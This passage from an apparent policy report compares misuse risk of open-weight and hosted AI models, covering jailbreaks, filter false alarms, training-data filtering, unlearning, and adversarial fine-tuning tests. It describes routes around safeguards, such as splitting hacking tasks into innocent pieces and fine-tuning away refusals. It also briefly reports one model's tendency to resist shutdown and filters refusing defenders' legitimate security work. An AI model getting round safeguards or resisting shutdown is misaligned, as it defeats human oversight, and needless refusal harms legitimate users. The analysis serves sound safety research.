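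A refusal rate also does not measure how useful the answers are. CAISI scored how much relevant detail GLM-5.2's answers contained, and found that public jailbreaks often made them less detailed. An attacker may therefore get past the refusal but receive an answer of little use. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether these answers were correct.

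A refusal also doesn't show what the model could have done. SaferAI's unfinished test is good evidence that Opus 4.7's safeguards were working, but it doesn't show how dangerous the model would be if they failed. Measuring that requires testing the model without guardrails. CAISI measured the abilities of several closed models with their outer safeguards disabled, then turned these back on to test the safeguards of the public versions.

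The largest limitation of an open-weight model's refusal rate is that it covers only the weights as the developer released them. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with the refusal training intact. It describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. An attacker using a closed model has to deal with the safeguards that CAISI tested, unless somebody steals the weights, so a 90% refusal rate on each model would not mean equal protection.

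### What strict filters cost

Filters also block people who mean no harm. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on Anthropic's live traffic and found that it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. An earlier system had refused 0.38%. These rates are low for the public as a whole, but the false alarms will fall mostly on people who work near the forbidden subjects. If 1% of exchanges concerned biology and every flag fell on those, the filter would interrupt 5% of them.

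Anthropic accepted much more disruption to legitimate use with Claude Fable 5, a public model it launched in 2026. It sorts hacking-related requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. The filters are meant to block all prohibited uses, as well as "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing, where professionals attack a client's systems with permission to find weak points. Anthropic says it will keep blocking this work until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust. It also blocks a large share of lower-risk requests, and sometimes benign ones, as a "safety margin" to reduce the chance that something dangerous gets through. In biology, Anthropic expected many false alarms at launch and sent blocked requests to a less capable model. It considered this worthwhile because misuse could be catastrophic.

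Defenders have already run into these limits. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for download, used GLM-5.2 to respond to an attack after a commercial model refused to help. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Fable 5's safeguards similarly flagged a team's request for a software security scan.

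Blocking legitimate users affects the comparison in two ways. Lost time and annoyed customers are part of the sacrifice that a developer weighs against the risk, and an open-weight developer can fairly point out that its users avoid these problems. But when a filter stops a defender from containing an attack, a regulator should add the extra damage to the closed model's residual risk. Otherwise the comparison credits the closed developer for blocking attackers without counting the damage caused by blocking defenders.

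### Noticing failures and repairing them

When a jailbreak works, a closed developer still has a chance to catch the person using it. Anthropic describes an espionage campaign in which people chose the targets and used Claude Code, its programming agent, to carry out much of the hacking. They got past the model's refusal training by splitting the work into small pieces that each looked innocent. Anthropic could still look across the whole account, and it disrupted the campaign. It could not have done so if the attackers had used downloaded weights.

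Monitoring of this kind works after the fact, so some damage may occur before anyone steps in. Its value also depends on the staff who read the alerts. A hosted service that keeps logs but never examines them should get little credit for being able to notice misuse.

Anthropic has also fixed a weakness in a model already in use. After researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, Anthropic trained a new classifier to close the gap. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. However, the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

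Outside research does more to protect closed models than open-weight ones. Anthropic invites security researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 so that it can fix them. A similar report about an open-weight model can improve only the developer's next release.

Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with hacking also considers whether they can be fixed soon. It adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. The total gives a grade from 0 to 4, with each step several times more serious than the last. Anthropic can then raise the grade for several reasons, including that no fix is likely soon. If a regulator applied the same scale to an open-weight model, a method for removing its safeguards would qualify for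 a higher grade on that ground unless it gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere.

A closed developer's ability to repair a safeguard protects people only if the developer is willing to use it. A regulator that uses a closed model as its benchmark should ask how long past repairs took and whether the developer tested that they worked.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the five points combine. Suppose that each year 100 novices and 10 skilled people try to use a model for serious harm, and the regulator counts how many succeed over three years.

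If the model is available only as a hosted service, its filters let through 2% of the novices and 40% of the skilled people:

100 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.40 = 6 successes a year

The table compares this with three versions of an open release. In the third, someone teaches the model what its developer removed and shares the result at the end of the first year. The example assumes that this restored version is as dangerous as weights protected by refusal training alone, and that everyone who wants it can find it.

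| Release | Novices who succeed | Skilled people who succeed | Successes a year | Successes in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 2% | 40% | 6 | 18 |
| Open weights with refusal training only | 60% | 100% | 70 | 210 |
| Open weights with dangerous knowledge removed | 3% | 60% | 9 | 27 |
| The same, but restored after one year | 3%, then 60% | 60%, then 100% | 9, then 70 | 149 |

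In the first year, removing the knowledge from an open model works nearly as well as hosting the model. A regulator that tested both on release day would find 9 expected successes for the open model and 6 for the hosted one, and might reasonably call the difference small. By the end of the third year, the open release has led to 149 successes, more than eight times as many as the hosted one, even though its developer has done nothing differently.

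The result depends mostly on how long the removal lasts. If it holds for *t* years out of three, the total is

9*t* + 70(3 − *t*) = 210 − 61*t*

Each additional month prevents about five successes. Even if the removal lasts all three years, the total is still 27, so to equal the hosted model the developer would also have to cut the skilled people's success rate from 60% to 30%.

The hosted model's low total depends just as much on repair. Suppose that after the first year someone publishes a jailbreak that makes the hosted model as easy to misuse as the open weights with refusal training only. If the developer fixes it within a month, the three-year total rises from 18 to about 23. If the developer never fixes it, the total is 146, almost the same as for the open model with its knowledge restored. An open-weight developer cannot make such a repair, so its protection has to last as long as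 the model remains useful to attackers.

Detecting misuse also helps, though less in this example. If bans lead half of the skilled attackers to give up after the first year, the hosted total falls from 18 to 14. That reduction disappears if those attackers switch to a model they can download.

The totals count every success equally, but a skilled attacker may cause far more harm than a novice. If each success by a skilled attacker is ten times as harmful as a novice's, open weights with only refusal training are about four times as harmful as the hosted model, instead of nearly twelve times. The gap narrows because the hosted filters let 40% of skilled attackers through.

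With different numbers, a well-protected open release could protect better than a badly run hosted service. A regulator would most need to know how much dangerous knowledge a developer can keep out of a model and how long it takes someone to put it back. Experiments on filtering training data have begun to measure both.

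## Removing dangerous abilities before release

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous abilities intact, so an attacker only has to remove the refusals. If a model never learned how to make a virus more transmissible, removing its refusals gains an attacker very little, because someone would first have to teach it the missing science. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is therefore the closest thing to a safeguard that stays in place wherever the weights are copied, and HSE's ranking of protections would place it above a filter.

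Developers mostly try to create such gaps by filtering the training data. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict trillions of words of general text. Later stages mostly teach it how to use that knowledge, for instance by answering questions. A subject that the developer keeps out of pretraining should therefore be hard to add back with a small amount of further training.

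### Filtering step by step

By 2025 several leading developers said they filtered harmful material from their training data, but none explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) described both. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the amount of text about dangerous biology in the training data.

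A developer first has to define the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues used a public test called WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for real weapons information. Experts wrote its multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what a bioweapons maker would need, such as which mutations appeared when H5N1 flu spread through the air between mammals. The test comes with 24,453 documents on the same subjects, which gave the team a sample of what to remove. A developer filtering data for a real product would have to decide for itself how much to remove of the material that both vaccine researchers and attackers can use. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not attempt this.

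Having a capable model screen the hundreds of millions of documents in a pretraining collection would take a lot of computation. The team therefore used a language model to extract key terms from the sample documents, and a simple program searched the whole collection for them. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. The rest could go to a small classifier that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell dangerous biology from ordinary text. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model did, and the full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

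The team built a strong and a weak version of the filter. The strong version skipped the classifier and removed every document containing two or more of the keywords. This removed 8.4% of the documents in pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase that used more specialised text. The weak version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5.0% of the documents there. The classifier had cleared nearly half the documents that the keywords caught in that phase, which suggests how much harmless science a keyword list removes.

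Each model then trained on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Filtering left less text, so the filtered models repeated a little of it to train for as long as the unfiltered model.

It is hard to measure how much knowledge filtering removed, because a model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The team threw out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also built a version of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side, and testers compare the probability it assigns to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

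### Attacking the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, in which developers train the model further after pretraining so that dangerous material scrambles its internal activity and ordinary material leaves it unchanged. The two methods worked about equally well against people who could only ask the model questions. Circuit breaking did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did better when the options were left out.

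Once attackers could alter the weights, filtering worked better than safeguards added after training. The team fine-tuned the models on the WMDP-Bio documents for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, while earlier safeguards added after training typically fail within several hundred steps. The team also fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions did not change. A hospital or school that adapts a filtered model is therefore much less likely to make it dangerous by accident.

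Three hundred million tokens is a lot compared with earlier tests, but only about 0.06% of the model's training data. Each attack took 17 hours on two chips, or about $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training material. The WMDP tests and document collections, which are fairly harmless, cost over $200,000 to make, and assembling dangerous documents would take rarer expertise. This would stop most lone attackers, though not a government, until someone who has assembled the documents shares them or the restored model.

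A more basic weakness of filtering is that an attacker can supply the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still use information in the prompt that they had not learned in training. Circuit breaking made this attack much harder, and models with both protections resisted a wider range of attacks than models with only one. But every defence, including the combination, failed when the team both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts.

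O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right document could just read it, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for a small model answering one question from one abstract than for a highly capable agent, which could search thousands of papers, reconcile their findings and explain the result to someone with no training in biology.

The team also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones. It had another model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors, then mixed them into the final training phase. This brought no clear gain over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The team suspects the documents taught the models enough about the style of biology to guess better.

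These results come from small models that were not trained as chatbots and correctly answered only about half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions even without a filter. Also, no set of tested attacks can prove that a cleverer one would fail.

### Does filtering hold up at scale?

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The main follow-up experiments of 2026 used even smaller models, but in several sizes, which makes it possible to look for a trend.

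In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. Models this small have too little knowledge of weapons to measure, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They compared dropping whole documents with removing individual tokens. A news story about farming might contain one sentence on food poisoning, and a token filter can hide that sentence and keep the rest. The classifier that selects the tokens has to use context, because "virus" can be a term from medicine or from computer security.

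Both methods became more effective as the models grew. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as badly as the largest filtered models with about 30 times less computing power for document filtering and more than 7,000 times less for token filtering. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. This suggests that, at least up to 1.8 billion weights, bigger models don't work out the missing subject from the rest of their training data.

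The results on tampering were less encouraging. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. Larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to reach that point. Filtering still resisted tampering better than RMU, a leading method for removing knowledge after training. At the largest size, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as the RMU model, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. The margin for document filtering is far smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents.

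### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

RMU is an example of unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge that a model already has. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject toward random values and tries to leave everything else unchanged. Unlearning appeals to developers because they can apply it to a finished model without paying for another pretraining run. Tamper-resistant training also tries to make the model harder to alter later, typically by simulating attacks during training.

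Both have a poor record when other researchers attack them. O'Brien and colleagues left out one well-known tamper-resistant method, TAR, partly because two other teams had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. The usual explanation is that training a model after it has acquired knowledge suppresses that knowledge without removing it from the weights, so a little more training can restore it.

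Glarou and Jaggi moved the suppression into pretraining in *DETER* (2026). They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the text by volume, and set some of them aside. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting these reserved documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to train on for the model to match the unfiltered model's performance on such papers.

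The table gives the results for models with about one billion weights. Loss measures error and rises as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Each figure is the increase over the unfiltered model's loss before any attack.

| Method | Rise in loss on medical questions | Rise in loss on biology questions | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
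| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU did the most damage to the model's medical answers but was almost the easiest protection to undo. A regulator that tested these models on release day would have rated RMU the safest. Suppression during pretraining damaged the medical answers nearly as much, lasted about 14 times as long, and reduced biology performance less.

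The table is also the strongest challenge yet to relying on filtering alone. The number of tokens needed to undo document filtering did not grow with model size. It was 0.13 million for a model with 113 million weights and 0.10 million, about 75,000 English words or a single book, for a model nine times that size. If an attacker's main difficulty is finding good material, as O'Brien and colleagues expect, a larger model would not have added to it. Suppression did become harder to undo as models grew, taking 0.39 million tokens at the smallest size and 2.09 million at the largest.

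The one-book result is hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens that the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. Much of the difference probably comes from what the two teams measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training a filtered model needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one. A model can make much of that progress by learning the vocabulary and layout of such papers, whereas answering a question about a particular virus requires knowing the relevant fact. But Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the attacker's best training settings for each model, and O'Brien and colleagues may have attacked less efficiently. Until someone runs both tests on the same large model, a regulator should not treat 300 million tokens as a general measure of how long filtering lasts.

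Suppression also has limits. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well past the point shown in the table, the suppressed model lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about twenty books' worth of text. Needing that much makes the attack harder for a novice but would hardly delay a well-funded group.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI described a similar attempt to remove hacking abilities from a commercial model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stages that follow pretraining. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as this training grew, and identified two causes. The general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning, included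 some security material, and the reinforcement learning exercises included security tasks. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

K3's refusals gave little protection. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 helped develop exploits without any pushback, though it could not manage the hardest ones. If K3.1 Pro complies as readily, most of its protection comes from the training that was left out.

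Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by training a second version without them. Both versions took an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. Each version received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's figures for two other models.

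| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Without the cuts, the extra training would have added 57.2 points to K3's score. With them it added 47.7, so the cuts prevented about one-sixth of the increase. An attacker may be able to make up the difference by trying more often. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, 81.0% in three attempts would mean about 43% for each attempt, and a fifth attempt would take the released model past the 90.5% it would have scored without the cuts. But the model may fail some tasks however often it tries, in which case the cuts protect more than this estimate suggests.

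K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, on this test, but would have beaten it with the security data. This fits Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), of not releasing weights that would advance the frontier of cyber ability. That aim is much less demanding than making the model unable to hack.

Moonshot deserves credit for training the comparison version and publishing both scores, which few developers have done. But it has not published the test, so nobody outside the company can check the scores or see which tasks the cuts affected. It also did not say whether further training restores the ability. It could have found out by fine-tuning the released model on security tasks and running the test again, much as OpenAI trained its own open-weight model for dangerous work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier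 Risks* (2025).

Restoring the ability would probably not take much training. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so cuts to the later stages of training could not remove whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Attackers can also learn from Moonshot's explanation what kind of training to put back. Outsiders can now try this, because the weights are on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page at Hugging Face. However, fine-tuning a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes far more hardware than most researchers have.

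### Why biology may be easier than hacking

The results for biology and hacking are not directly comparable because the models, tests and stages of training all differed. But there are good reasons to expect filtering to work better in biology than in hacking.

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of particular findings. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, a company that publishes its own models, gives protocols, reagents and experimental conditions as examples. A model learns these from specific documents and can't easily deduce, for instance, the temperature at which a certain culture grows best, so filtering those documents out of its training data should keep it from learning them. Thinking Machines treats this as a hypothesis and warns that a capable enough model may reason its way back to some of what was removed, and that dangerous and ordinary knowledge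 may be too closely mixed to separate cleanly.

The sorting is easier for specialised biological models, which train on genetic or protein sequences, because developers can leave out whole groups of viruses. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. The open version of ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) was the first study to test how well such filtering resists fine-tuning and whether larger models resist better.

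Hacking depends more on skill than on facts. To exploit a flaw, an attacker has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program handles memory, write a short program, see why it failed and try again. Programmers do the same things when they fix bugs, and defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it. A developer that removed all the text that teaches these skills would have a model nobody wanted for coding. K3.1 Pro still solved most of Moonshot's tasks after the company removed the material it had labelled as security, possibly because the remaining programming text taught the same skills.

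The missing facts are also easier to supply for hacking. Moonshot's test gave the model the source code and a hint, and a real attacker can often do the same because so much important software is public. *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtered models make good use of supplied information, in that case abstracts.

Restoring a hacking ability is probably easier than restoring a biological one, too. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit worked, so an attacker can let the model practise on thousands of old software flaws and reward its successes automatically. In biology, the equivalent check is a laboratory experiment, which takes skilled people, equipment and often weeks. An attacker retraining a filtered biology model therefore depends much more on documents other people have written.

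Filtering works least well on unwanted habits. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with experiments that removed toxic text from the training data, which sometimes made models easier to talk into bad behaviour. The researchers suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can develop without specific documents. A tendency to resist being switched off, like the one Concordia AI found in DeepSeek's V4 Pro, may also develop this way, in which case a developer could not expect to remove it by deleting documents.

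### What legitimate users lose

A developer that hosts its own model can exempt a vetted laboratory or security firm from its filters. Removing knowledge from an open-weight model before release affects every user, including vaccine researchers who need that knowledge.

The experiments understate this drawback. O'Brien and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability, and they tested school and college biology separately. But they left virology and medical genetics out of both measures because these overlap with the material they wanted to remove. Their result is therefore reassuring about teaching biology but provides very little evidence about the effect on virology research. Removing medical material also weakened models' knowledge of biology. Rathi and Radford found only a slight decline, while in Glarou and Jaggi's one-billion-weight models, document filtering raised the loss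 on biology questions by about a third as much as on medical ones.

Filtering can also make it harder to teach a model which questions to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model learned this well, but the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. A developer that plans to add refusal training after filtering should test the two together.

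The cuts seem to have done little damage to K3.1 Pro's ordinary programming. Moonshot AI reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Measuring the damage would require the score of the version without the cuts. Defenders are the most likely to notice it, because they write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious or to test a client's systems with permission. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review, and the cuts will have made the model somewhat worse at that.

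Legitimate users can fine-tune the missing knowledge back in, just as attackers can. A hospital could restore medical knowledge to one of Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models with very little text. Any method that makes this harder for attackers also makes it harder for the hospital, because fine-tuning changes the weights in the same way whoever does it.

A developer can avoid part of this trade-off by keeping a fuller model on its own servers for vetted users and publishing only the filtered one. If the cuts come late in training, as Moonshot's did, the two versions can share the expensive pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement, in which the developer hosts the filtered model and connects it to a database of the missing knowledge only for users it trusts. This takes advantage of filtering's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use the missing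 knowledge when given it.

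## Testing and staged release before the weights go out

An open-weight developer still has to find out what people could do with a model's weights, whatever it has filtered out of the model or trained into it. Users can start changing the model on the day it comes out, so the developer has to test the versions they could make, including the most dangerous ones, as well as the model it plans to publish.

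A closed developer has an easier task because outsiders cannot freely retrain its model. It can therefore test the whole service and count the protection from its filters, identity checks and monitoring. It still has to allow for attackers who get past the filters, and for thieves who copy the weights and run the model without the filters. In the notation used above, testing the service helps it estimate *H*, but estimating *W* requires a separate test.

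A closed developer that lets customers fine-tune its model on its own servers falls between the open-weight and fully closed cases. Those customers may weaken the model's refusals, on purpose or by accident, but the developer can inspect their training examples and test the result before anyone uses it.

### Three tests of one model

Testing a model as shipped means leaving every protection on. Guardrail-free testing switches off the external protections but leaves the weights unchanged. Concordia AI ran both kinds of test in its shutdown tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The model can still refuse during a guardrail-free test, and refusals can't be distinguished from a lack of knowledge in the score.

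In a test after adversarial further training, also called worst-case testing, the developer retrains the model as an attacker might, to comply with dangerous requests and get better at dangerous work, then measures what the new version can do. Whom the results apply to depends on whether the weights are public, because that affects who could do this retraining.

| Test | Closed model: whom the result describes | Open-weight model: whom the result describes |
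|---|---|---|
| As shipped | Almost everyone who uses the service | Users of the developer's own service |
| Guardrail-free | People who get past the filters | Anyone who runs the downloaded weights unchanged |
| After adversarial further training | A skilled thief | Any skilled attacker, and anyone with whom that attacker shares the result |

Even worst-case testing gives only a minimum estimate of what attackers could do with a model, since a real attacker may have better data or a cleverer method than the testers, and will have better tools in two years. An open-weight developer can't correct an underestimate by tightening its filters after release, as a closed developer can, so it needs to leave a margin between the test result and the level of ability it considers too dangerous to publish.

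### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a worst-case test on gpt-oss-120b before releasing the open-weight model in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That refusal rate does not show how the model will behave after someone retrains it.

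The team chose two risk areas, biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks a third, AI's ability to improve itself, but considered gpt-oss too far from a dangerous level for a little extra training to matter.

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect material on dangerous subjects, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. It assumed the attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, which is sensible because a group that could would gain much less from the release. In practice, OpenAI's team used the company's own most effective training methods, an advantage that few real attackers have.

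OpenAI's safety framework defines a "High" level of ability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The company compared the results with those of its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High in both areas. A retrained gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would therefore also be below High. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get out of a closed model through jailbreaks or by splitting a dangerous question into harmless parts.

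The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a biology test of practical laboratory know-how but did worse on OpenAI's three other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task.

A model's score before retraining can reveal little about what it can do afterward. One of these tests requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, but after the retraining it scored higher than the experts. Most of the improvement across the biology tests came from removing the refusals and from training the model to use a web browser better.

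The team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained version of gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, and on SecureBio's tests it scored 3 to 5 points higher than the DeepSeek model with web browsing. But on most of OpenAI's own tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

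In cybersecurity, retraining achieved very little. Training the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. The retrained model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete any of five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so retraining had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

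Repeated attempts would have helped an attacker more than retraining did. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live network would probably attract attention.

The study also tested one of OpenAI's precautions, which was to roughly halve the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training. OpenAI hadn't done this for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. With the refusals removed from both, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. Halving the text still leaves plenty to learn from, so this doesn't contradict the stronger results that O'Brien and colleagues got by removing nearly all of the flagged material. But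 a developer that claimed credit for the halving without testing it would have had no evidence that it offered any protection.

### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to what people could already do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights, but the company also considers how attacks might happen and which safeguards are available.

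OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio helped with the outside tests and METR commented on the work. The study's limitations matter more, and they affect its two conclusions differently. The team used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and it did not try restoring the biology documents it had filtered out. A real attacker could do better in each respect, so the finding that gpt-oss stays below High is less certain than it looks, especially in biology, where the retrained model already scored about the same as o3 on the outside tests.

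The comparison with other open-weight models probably makes the release look like a bigger advance than it was, because the team retrained gpt-oss but not its competitors. The team still concluded that gpt-oss added little in biology, so that conclusion is fairly strong. In cybersecurity, the team compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the study provides no direct evidence on whether gpt-oss was a better hacking tool than the other open models.

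These results are also more than a year old. gpt-oss could not finish a simulated network without hints, while GLM-5.3 comes close to Claude Mythos Preview at building working exploits. The same test on a current open-weight model might well give reason against publishing its weights. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

This test needs a budget in the millions, but a company that can train a leading model already has the staff, software and chips to run it. Such a company would struggle to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk of publishing a model it can never recall. A developer of a much weaker model has a better case for a cheaper test. If its model, with refusals removed, scores far below a stronger open model that has already passed a worst-case test, the full test would probably add little information.

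Worst-case testing also creates the model the developer is worried about. OpenAI kept the retrained weights private and described its methods only in outline. An open-weight developer that runs this kind of test needs good security for the retrained weights, even if it plans to release the ordinary version.

### Why larger models need more testing

Dombrowski and colleagues built their Safety Gap Toolkit to measure how much of a model's apparent safety disappears along with its safeguards. They call a model's ability to give accurate help with harmful requests its effective dangerous capability, and estimate it as

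effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on a test of weapons-related knowledge, such as WMDP-Bio. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it answers instead of refusing. The safety gap is the difference between the model's score without its safeguards and its score as released.

The team tested Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The gap widened with size in both families. Among the Llama models, accuracy on dangerous biology rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. The released versions typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the stripped versions complied with up to 95%.

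Suppose that every Llama model complied with exactly 5% of requests before and 95% after. The gap would be

0.55 × (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 0.50 for the smallest model

0.85 × (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 0.77 for the largest

These figures understate the difference in knowledge between the models because random guessing alone would score 25%. Corrected for guessing, the smallest model's score is about 40% and the largest model's is about 80%.

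With safeguards on, however, the effective dangerous capability of most models was below 0.05 and stayed roughly constant as model size increased, because larger models had more knowledge but also refused more reliably. A regulator that saw only these results would have concluded that a model with 405 billion weights was about as safe to publish as one with a billion.

Dombrowski and colleagues stripped the safeguards in two ways, and doing so barely changed what the models knew. One method made the answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though the loss was smaller for larger models, and the other did almost no damage. An attacker can therefore remove the safeguards without making the model noticeably worse.

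The Llama and Qwen models in the study are old by December 2026 standards, and their developers protected them mainly through refusal training. A model with well-filtered data might have a smaller gap, because filtering reduces accuracy and removing the refusals does not restore it. The formula may also overstate the danger, since it assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as the harmless ones on the test. Still, the trend is a good reason not to test a small model and assume that larger versions are equally safe. Developers often release several sizes at once, and the largest most needs a worst-case test.

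### Reporting results before and after mitigation

Dombrowski and colleagues recommend testing a model's abilities both with and without its safeguards. Comparing the two results shows what kind of protection the developer is relying on, which the as-shipped result can't show alone. Suppose two open-weight models each give useful help with 4% of dangerous requests as shipped. After adversarial further training, one helps with 70% and the other with 10%. The first developer has relied on refusals, while the second has probably kept the dangerous knowledge out of its model.

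A developer should also report test results from before it applied a mitigation, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the mitigation had any effect. Moonshot did this for its cuts to the security training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI had no version of gpt-oss trained on the full biology data, so it had to use o4-mini as a rough substitute for comparison.

The comparison works best if only one thing changes. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own Kimi K3 service, with its filter active and the model reasoning before it answered, with another host's copy of the official weights, with no filter and reasoning turned off. This fairly represents two products a customer might buy, but it can't show how much protection the filter gave, because the reasoning changed as well. Agarwal also ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro through the same tests at about the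 same time, which makes it easier to notice when a strange result comes from the test itself.

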